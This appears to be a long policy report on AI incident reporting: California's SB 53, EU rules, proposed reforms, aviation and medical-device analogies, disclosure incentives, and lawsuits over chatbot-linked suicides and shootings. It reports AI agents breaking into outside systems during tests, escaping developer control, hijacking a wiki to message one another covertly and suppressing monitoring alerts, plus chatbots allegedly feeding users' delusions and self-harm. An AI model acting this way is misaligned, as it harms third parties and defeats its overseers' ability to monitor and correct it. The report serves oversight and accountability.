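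The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", which supports reporting it. It also wrote that the models were fixated on solving one narrow test, which suggests a smaller danger. Officials could reasonably decide either way, but the case for a mandatory report is stronger than it appeared at the hearing. Bauer-Kahan left deception out when she listed the law's thresholds for Snow, and the hearing's background paper omitted it too.

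Snow was also speaking 16 days before METR and Redwood published their analysis. His office still took a narrow view of SB 53 in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

California legislators set a high threshold for reporting incidents under SB 53. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed late amendments that limited certain categories of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right, but SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 doesn't.

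The state also gets information from the regular summaries of internal-use risk described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A summary might mention agents that keep escaping, but it reflects the company's assessment of risk and cannot include an escape the company missed.

KQED reported that an older California law requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach, but that no comparable rule requires disclosure by a company whose AI did the hacking.

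### How the other break-ins came to light

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to begin checking its own records on 23 July. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats policy at the company, told the August hearing that the review covered about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. She said an outside evaluator had left the tests connected to the internet by mistake, so the models had not broken out of a closed environment. She added that the three organisations had names very similar to the examples in the test instructions.

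The earliest of these intrusions happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Rep. Casar's office. The members also complained that Anthropic would not give them information they requested. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the victims had not noticed either. They might never have found out if Anthropic had not looked for intrusions.

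Meta disclosed a break-in too, days after OpenAI's announcement, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

In another case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and filled it with roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, and its leadership had known for weeks. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour and promised to publish a disclosure framework.

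The longest gap was in Australia, where an AI agent gained access in June to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. This was discovered in August, and notice was given on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access. That notice would have missed a 72-hour deadline counted from discovery, and also a 15-day deadline unless the discovery came on or after 26 August.

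### What the European Union received

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. OpenAI also filed an incident report about the German wiki. A spokesperson for the European Commission confirmed the second report but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 of the AI Act requires.

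It is also unclear whether European law required either report. TNW points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a developer has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype it never meant to release. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available, so OpenAI could not use that argument for the whole incident. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice. If the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, an initial report was due around 25 July.

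The EU rules are harder to apply to the wiki case. The agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly fits.

Europe's rules still got information to officials that California's did not. But GovAI notes that they did not require an independent investigation of the attack or routine sharing by OpenAI of what it learned with other developers. The Commission also had little power to press for more in July. Its AI Office could not demand access to models or restrict them from the market until 2 August (Borak, 2026, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*). Later in August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) described this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

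### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, concludes that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report such incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. Its brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
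3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution, so that investigators can trace an agent to whoever is running it. Hugging Face went public on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve. OpenAI deleted its agents' messages on 4 July, and a preservation rule would have settled whether it had to keep copies.
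6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which limit the penalties for companies that come forward.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would do the most to close the gap in California. SB 53 already covers internal use, but mostly when that use leads to an injury or a catastrophe, which a well-run test should never cause. An independent investigation could also have examined what OpenAI knew in May and June, which METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate.

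None of this helps much if a company doesn't notice what its agents are doing. OpenAI's proposal of 21 August deals with that problem more directly. OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It defines these as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls.

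The word "could" would cover some near misses. But the published wording calls for monitoring and does not mention a new duty to report the findings. It is also limited to confidential information, so it might not cover the agents' takeover of the wiki, a public site.

OpenAI had fought SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2025 it wrote to Governor Newsom about the drawbacks of fragmented regulation. Diario TI says the letter did not mention SB 53 by name. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, mocked OpenAI's account of its past support for the law but welcomed the specific request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to hear it from OpenAI.

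Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for a much wider change. They object that the computing threshold in New York's law misses much of what makes an agent dangerous, such as how independently it acts, which tools it can use and where it is deployed. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads from one device to another) that adapted its strategy as it spread. Guru told the California hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and questioned whether the current threshold was right.

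Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually cannot see how people use them, so a reporting duty that falls only on developers will produce few reports about these models. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting across the deployment supply chain, which would presumably include companies that host models or build agents on them. This is the right place to look for many incidents, but the wider duty would also cover small firms that have never dealt with a safety regulator. Matias and Zhang also call for common standards and for systems that make reporting cheaper.

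### Objections to reporting more

The cost of reporting is modest for a large developer compared with what it spends on training. It matters more to a small company that builds customer-service agents on someone else's model. The cost also depends on how many offices want a report, in what form and by when, which is one reason companies ask the states to coordinate their rules.

Regulators may also receive too many trivial reports. Agents frequently try things they shouldn't, such as opening a blocked website, and an office that had to read about every attempt could miss a serious one. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses getting actionable information to the right people, which sending many minor reports would not do.

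The figures from 2026 suggest that a careful definition could keep the number of reports manageable. Anthropic found three break-ins in about 141,000 logs. OpenAI counted more than 80 occasions on which agents escaped its control in tests, according to California's complaint. One office could read that many reports in a year. A rule limited to agents that reach systems outside the test environment without permission would have covered the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three cases, while leaving out most failed attempts. Wei and Heim discuss both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, and a state could combine them by requiring reports above a threshold and inviting reports of lesser events.

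Security is the strongest objection to fast, detailed reports. In July, OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. A full report filed within 72 hours might have described that flaw before the software's maker could fix it, and a leak from the state's files would have helped attackers exploit it. Confidentiality reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A better approach is to require the basic facts quickly and the technical details only after the flaw is fixed. The state laws already require only a short description at first, so they would need little change.

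### Amendments so far

California lawmakers do not appear to have added near misses or break-ins during testing to SB 53's list. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and TNW reported on 24 August that it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. Any bill would now have to start afresh in the next two-year session, which begins in December 2026.

Another California bill, SB 813, would create a commission on AI safety standards. The state senate had passed it by 31 votes to 7 before a committee hearing on 1 July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The bill was therefore not written in response to the Hugging Face attack.

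On 4 September the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate a safety pact of their own, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them explaining that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They did not offer the pact as a replacement for legislation.

California's government published recommendations for new AI safety legislation on 18 November. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the recommendations include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. These are proposals to lawmakers and do not change what a developer must report today.

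## What makes a developer report candidly when a report can be used against it?

An incident report can warn other developers about a fault before it causes another accident, but it can also help somebody sue the company that wrote it. A full report explains what went wrong, when staff noticed and what they did next, and a plaintiff has to prove much the same things. The company's lawyers have reason to keep the report vague, even though engineers at other companies need the details.

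California's suit against OpenAI draws heavily on the company's own words. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's count of escapes, its disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report a month later which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other laboratories can learn from the last two. OpenAI had also called the July attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Having published that warning, OpenAI would struggle to argue in a negligence suit that a similar escape next year was a surprise.

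Saying less is also risky. In the complaint, California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which quotes the complaint from CyberScoop. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026). No court has ruled on the dispute.

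### What silence costs

Suppose a developer discovers an incident that it must report. It expects disclosure to cost it $20 million in lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that it will be caught and fined up to $1 million. The fine matches California's maximum for one violation, and the other figures are invented.

The expected fine is 20% of $1 million, or $0.2 million. Nobody would spend $20 million to avoid that, so the fine alone would not get a developer to report.

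But discovering the silence also reveals the incident, so the developer then pays the $20 million as well as the fine. The expected cost of silence is therefore 20% of $21 million, or $4.2 million. Reporting still costs far more. To close the gap with fines alone, the state would need a fine of $80 million.

Other people can change this calculation by making discovery more likely. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that an employee tells the authorities and a 50% chance that a victim traces the incident to the developer. If all three chances are independent, the probability that nobody finds out is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%, so the chance of discovery rises from 20% to 72%.

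Courts can also make a developer pay for concealment itself. In California, for instance, a jury can award punitive damages on top of compensation if a defendant intentionally concealed an important fact in order to injure someone or deprive them of their rights. The last row of the table below adds $10 million for punitive damages.

| | Chance of discovery | Cost if discovered | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting |
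|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine only** | 20% | $1 million | $0.2 million | $20 million |
| **Fine and costs of disclosure** | 20% | $21 million | $4.2 million | $20 million |
| **With a possible whistleblower and an alert victim** | 72% | $21 million | $15.1 million | $20 million |
| **With $10 million more for concealment** | 72% | $31 million | $22.3 million | $20 million |

Reporting costs less than silence only in the last row. Without the whistleblower and the victim, the extra liability would do little, because at a 20% chance of discovery it adds only $2 million to the expected cost of silence. A government can also make reporting less costly. At a 20% chance of discovery, legal protections would have to cut the cost of reporting from $20 million to below $4.2 million to make it cheaper than silence.

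The victim's actions help to explain why OpenAI came forward in July. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have counted on staying hidden. The risk of being found out explains Anthropic's disclosure less well, because two of its three victims had noticed nothing. Anthropic may have expected to lose less by admitting to break-ins after OpenAI had done so, or its managers may have thought disclosure was right whatever the consequences.

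Governments have also begun to sue developers for failing to report. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who later carried out a mass shooting at a school, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If that claim succeeds, developers will have to consider their liability for warnings they did not give.

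### Seven design choices and nine industries

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The table compares California's SB 53 with NASA's confidential aviation reporting system on each one.

| Design choice | Options | SB 53 | NASA's aviation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy goal** | Safety learning or accountability | Mostly accountability | Learning |
| **Who submits and who receives** | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders, governments | Developers, and members of the public if they wish, to the state's emergency office | Anyone, but mostly aviation workers, to NASA |
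| **Type of incident** | Safety, security or rights | Safety, and security if someone is hurt | Safety |
| **How far the risk has developed** | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly harm | Hazards and near misses, but not accidents |
| **Enforcement** | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary |
| **Anonymity** | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, but officials know the company | Confidential, then stripped of names |
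| **What follows a report** | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing among officials, anonymised annual summaries | Safety alerts and a public database |

The two columns differ on nearly every line. This fits Wei and Heim's finding, from nine industries, that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability. An industry that wants both may need several systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, alongside its mandatory reports.

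Candor also depends on who receives the reports. Mandatory reports usually go to regulators because regulators can act on them. But regulators may avoid asking for reports that would make their own supervision look poor. Agencies without the power to punish find it easier to win the trust of those who report to them.

Mandatory reporting to officials who can punish has worked in some cases. Wei and Heim cite research on state laws that make companies report data breaches to attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies improved their security. Some of those laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption to stay silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Breach complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Carmakers similarly exploited vague federal rules on safety defects. One denied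 that a problem affected safety and later recalled vehicles for it.

Few of the nine industries could learn much from harmful incidents alone. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim describe a consensus that companies and workers who report their own near misses should not be punished, whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary.

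### How NASA collects pilots' mistakes

NASA's system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Dulles Airport in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. The FAA decided to collect reports of such near misses. Because it can fine pilots and suspend their licences, it asked NASA, which can do neither, to receive the reports. The system began operating in April 1976.

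The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report, with contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It passes crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA, with the names attached.
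3. For all other reports, NASA's analysts contact the reporter if they need more information. They then stamp the strip with the time and return it without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes anything that could identify the reporter or other people in the report.
5. NASA alerts organisations that can fix the hazard and publishes selected reports in a searchable database.

The FAA may not use these reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone. It can still act on evidence from another source, such as a controller who saw the mistake. In that case it may record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension under four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must prove, usually with the returned strip,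 that he or she reported to NASA within ten days of the violation or of when he or she should have noticed it.

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million. It has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Workers seem to trust the system, given how many reports they file, but nobody has a complete count of near misses, so the share that goes unreported is unknown.

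Researchers can estimate the share of incidents that are reported only where they have other evidence of what happened. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife reached the FAA's databases. At least ten other systems supplemented the main database. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed incident reporting in healthcare and found that voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

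A railway version of NASA's reporting system did much worse. Only 23 of some 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect AI would have similar trouble. AI companies compete hard and guard technical details, and their employees have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other programmes.

NASA's promise also protects individual workers more than it protects airlines. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear an employer than a regulator. A confidential channel for engineers could therefore reassure the people who notice near misses without protecting their companies from lawsuits. Hiding the source of a report would be harder than in aviation, though, because so few companies train frontier models.

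### The developers' private exchange

The AI industry's closest equivalent to such a channel is the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange, which serves companies rather than individual employees. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part under a voluntary agreement that members signed in March 2025. They share three kinds of information: exploitable flaws, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities, including hacking and autonomous action. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security.

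In its brief of 12 May 2026, the Forum argues that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or an advantage for competitors. It wants governments to reserve mandatory reports for clearly defined, serious incidents and leave near misses mostly to voluntary channels. It also asks that participation in an exchange not trigger a duty to report, and that deadlines not assume a company has already found the root cause.

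A short initial report would easily meet the last request. The case for leaving out near misses is weaker, and the Forum's members have an obvious interest in leaving them out. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents caused an outage inside the company. They later broke into Hugging Face, two months after the brief. If OpenAI had shared a warning about the outage through the exchange, other developers might have learned from it, but the Forum's list of participants doesn't include Hugging Face or the state officials who enforce the reporting laws.

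The Forum calls its first year promising and says the shared information led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief does not give examples or the number of exchanges. In a November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the details of the exchange's use unclear and found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. California's law has since required the large developers to report some incidents, whether or not they have joined an exchange.

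*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Brass and several colleagues, proposes a stronger voluntary arrangement. Developers would pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they reported in good faith. In the worked example, the risk of losing a $10 million deposit would have the same effect as the $10 million of liability for concealment. Companies would still have to agree to join, which the railways mostly did not.

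### Accidents and faulty medical devices

Aviation treats accidents differently from near misses. After an accident, the aircraft's operator must notify the NTSB immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. The NTSB leads the investigation and invites the airline, the manufacturer and others with technical knowledge to take part. It publishes its conclusions and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or order a company to make the changes. According to Wei and Heim, companies cooperate more because the NTSB is not a regulator. Companies that take part also get early access to information about the accident.

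Federal law keeps the NTSB's accident report, including its finding of probable cause, out of lawsuits for damages. Families still have access to much of the evidence behind that finding, because they can use the factual records that investigators collect, question the airline's employees and hire experts. The Board's rules also exclude representatives of claimants and insurers from the investigation, so a family's lawyer cannot steer it towards questions that would help in court.

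AI has no equivalent body. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose the outside researchers and limited what they would examine. CSET recommends an independent agency for significant AI incidents, along with mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and a channel for the public. Such an agency would need legal power to obtain agents' logs and staff who can read them.

Medical device law treats two reporters of the same event differently. A hospital that learns a device may have contributed to a patient's death must notify both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The manufacturer must then send the FDA its own report, normally within 30 days. Federal law bars plaintiffs from using the hospital's report in a private lawsuit, unless the hospital knew it was false. The manufacturer's report has no such protection. An analysis that Wei and Heim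 cite estimates that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from device manufacturers under mandatory rules. So companies will file many reports even if plaintiffs can use the reports in court, at least when a regulator can inspect the companies and remove their products from sale. The figure doesn't measure how candid the reports are or how many are missing.

The device rules suggest a way to protect some AI incident reports and not others. A business that runs an agent on another company's model may notice a dangerous failure that it did not cause. Protecting the business's report from being used against it would encourage it to share this valuable information, while the developer's own reports could still be used against the developer.

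### What victims would give up

American courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it. They usually don't let the plaintiff use a later repair as proof of earlier carelessness, because that might discourage companies from making repairs. But many courts don't extend that rule to the investigation that led to the repair. A developer may therefore ask its lawyers to direct the investigation, which can keep its communications with them confidential, but not the underlying facts.

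Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms fearing litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery. The survey covers doctors' stated intentions, not AI companies' behavior, but it suggests that legal exposure discourages at least some reports.

Each remedy has a different price for the people an incident harms:

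| Remedy | What it does for reporting | What victims lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidentiality** | Reduces bad publicity and protects security details | They may never learn that the incident affected them |
| **Bar on use in court** | Makes a frank report less dangerous | A written account from the company, which may be their best evidence |
| **Reduced penalties** | Rewards a company that comes forward | No compensation, since fines go to the state, but some deterrence |
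| **Independent investigation** | Produces an account the company did not write | Control over the questions, and the conclusions if a court cannot hear them |
| **Duty to preserve data** | Makes a false or partial report easier to expose | No evidence, though stored conversations may expose private details |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Makes silence more likely to fail | Almost nothing |

Reducing penalties is the cheapest concession, but under the state AI laws it would accomplish the least. A developer that reports truthfully and on time already avoids the fine for not reporting. Its report might show that it broke its own safety framework, which can bring a separate penalty, but in the worked example even waiving $1 million would leave most of the $20 million in place. A safe harbour large enough to matter would also have to limit private claims or suits by attorneys general, which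 would shift much of the cost of the incentive to injured people.

A rule that keeps incident reports out of court is easier to defend if it covers only the report itself. Plaintiffs could still demand logs, question engineers and prove the same facts another way. The FAA's promise is broader because it also covers information derived from a report, but it limits punishment by the regulator and does not decide who compensates an injured passenger. If an AI law applied the broader wording to private lawsuits, a developer could argue that almost any later evidence came from its report, and the two sides would spend months disputing that.

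Even a narrow bar is unfair if the victims don't know they have a claim. If Anthropic had filed a confidential report about its models' break-ins and told nobody else, the two victims that hadn't noticed the break-ins would have had no reason to ask for its logs. A law that protects a report should require the developer to notify the people and organisations affected by the incident. It should also protect only honest reports. Kolt and Brass pair their proposed liability safe harbour with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggest that independent auditors could help to detect it.

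Preserving records matters for the same reason. Myrow reports that fifteen states other than California demanded that OpenAI keep its records of the Hugging Face incident. The demand can't recover the agents' messages that OpenAI had already deleted. The Future of Life Institute notes that Europe's code of practice requires signatories to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but the most useful rule would also cover agents' logs from before anyone recognised an incident.

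Whistleblowers are the hardest source of information for a company to control. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and update the employee each month on their response. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

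The special protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on an unrelated product team or a contractor at an outside testing firm may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law gives employees broader protection when they report suspected illegal activity, but a near miss involving an AI agent may not break any law. Staff may most need protection when they report incidents that the reporting rules leave out.

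Anyone can still approach the state. When Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, his office invited people with information about the Hugging Face attack or similar incidents to come forward, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). An anonymous tip may contain too little detail to investigate, and officials can't ask its author for more. NASA avoids that problem by keeping a reporter's contact details until its analysts have finished asking questions.

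## Which deaths and injuries have led to lawsuits, and how far have the suits got?

Private plaintiffs have sued chatbot developers over suicides, delusions, killings by users and harmful medical advice. Nearly all of the suits are against OpenAI or Character.AI. The first suits against Character.AI ended in confidential settlements, and the cases against OpenAI are at an early stage. No court appears to have found either company liable for a death or an injury.

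Most of what follows is allegation. Developers often respond to a lawsuit first with a motion to dismiss. To rule on it, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy. If the motion fails, the plaintiff can go on to collect evidence but has not yet proved anything.

### How many suits there are

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 product liability suits on 7 November 2025, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. The site had counted six on 2 November, before the seven suits of 6 November were filed.

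The total has grown a great deal since then. The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco alone had 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a report by the local news site The San Francisco Focal. There are also about thirty federal complaints over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, several suits over a shooting at Florida State University, and the Soelberg estate's suit. Together, these make more than 60 suits against OpenAI, assuming that plaintiffs have not withdrawn any. The figure leaves out newer cases against Character.AI.

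### Suicides of minors

Megan Garcia brought the first lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died. He had used Character.AI to role-play with a bot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to The Nation, he told the bot in their last conversation that he loved it and would "come home", and it urged him to do so. Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida, alleging that the product was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings.

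Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. It compared the case to one from the 1980s in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the main claims go forward: product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment (that the defendants had profited unfairly). She was not prepared at that stage to treat the bot's output as protected speech.

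Conway also kept Google and the founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, says the judge accepted that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the product's dangers. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the parties settled before the court reached the merits, so Conway did not rule on whether either allegation was true.

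The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death is still open. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025, aged 16. His parents allege that the chatbot told him he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him prepare for his death.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* summarises the company's formal answer, in which OpenAI points to problems Adam already had. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to respond to his questions about self-harm and directed him to relatives, crisis lines or other help more than 100 times. The Raines could ask why, if ChatGPT recognised the danger that often, OpenAI had not designed it to end the conversations or alert somebody. No court has yet decided whose account is right.

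The Habib family's suit may test OpenAI's argument about earlier problems. Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represents the Habibs, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI will find it harder to blame something other than ChatGPT.

### What the Character.AI settlements hide

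Character.AI and Google settled a first group of cases on confidential terms in January 2026, and more families were filing suits in June (Levine, 2026, *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*). The settlements aren't evidence that the companies were at fault, since a defendant may pay to avoid legal costs and bad publicity even if it expects to win.

Outsiders don't know how much the families received or how much of it Google paid. Other families therefore have no benchmark when they negotiate, and outsiders can't tell whether the payments were large enough to influence a developer's decisions. Google's share matters because Google is by far the richer of the two companies, and Conway's ruling had left open the possibility that a company could be liable for supporting another company's chatbot.

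The terms may also restrict what the families and their lawyers can say, or what they can do with any internal documents they obtained.

The litigation still helped later plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law helped prepare the Raine suit and based it largely on the claims and findings in the Character.AI cases, according to a petition published with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Lawyers can also cite Conway's decision because it is public, although judges elsewhere need not agree with it.

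### Delusions that led to violence

The estates of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, blame OpenAI for different deaths. In December 2025, Adams' estate, represented by First County Bank, sued in San Francisco Superior Court over her killing. It alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose", Legal Newsline reports.

On 29 December, Soelberg's estate filed a lawsuit over his suicide in federal court, also in San Francisco. According to its complaint, ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. The estate says the chatbot eventually convinced him that his mother wanted to kill him. It also says neither death would have happened without his "relationship" with ChatGPT. The complaint mentions his divorce and his struggles with alcohol, which OpenAI could cite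 as other causes.

OpenAI first responded to the federal case by asking the court to end or pause it as a duplicate of the state case. The company also accused the family of shopping for a favourable court and of seeking to recover twice for the same events. Judge Seeborg refused the request. A federal court can defer to a parallel state case only in "exceptional" circumstances, and he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling did not address what caused either death.

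Most of the people who have sued over delusions did not hurt anyone else. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, for example, sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

In April a woman sued OpenAI because she feared future violence. She alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Within about a week, on 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so it had to do very little to comply.

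### Help to an attacker

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at Florida State University and wounded five other people. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida on 10 May 2026. EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026) describes the suit as probably the first over the shooting. Joshi also sued the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, who was then awaiting trial for murder.

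Joshi alleges that Ikner consulted ChatGPT for months and was still using it minutes before the attack. According to WUSF's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role* (2026), he asked it when the student union was busiest. Joshi argues that anyone who had read all the conversations would have realised he was planning to hurt people. FlaglerLive's *Victim's Family Alleges in Lawsuit that FSU Shooter Was 'Co-Conspiring' with ChatGPT* reports that her claims against OpenAI include negligence, defective design and wrongful death, and that she wants compensation.

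OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage violence. In September it asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied in October that free speech law doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

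Other plaintiffs have joined her, including Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reported Gourley's suit in August. Several plaintiffs later revised their complaints, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the revised complaints too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

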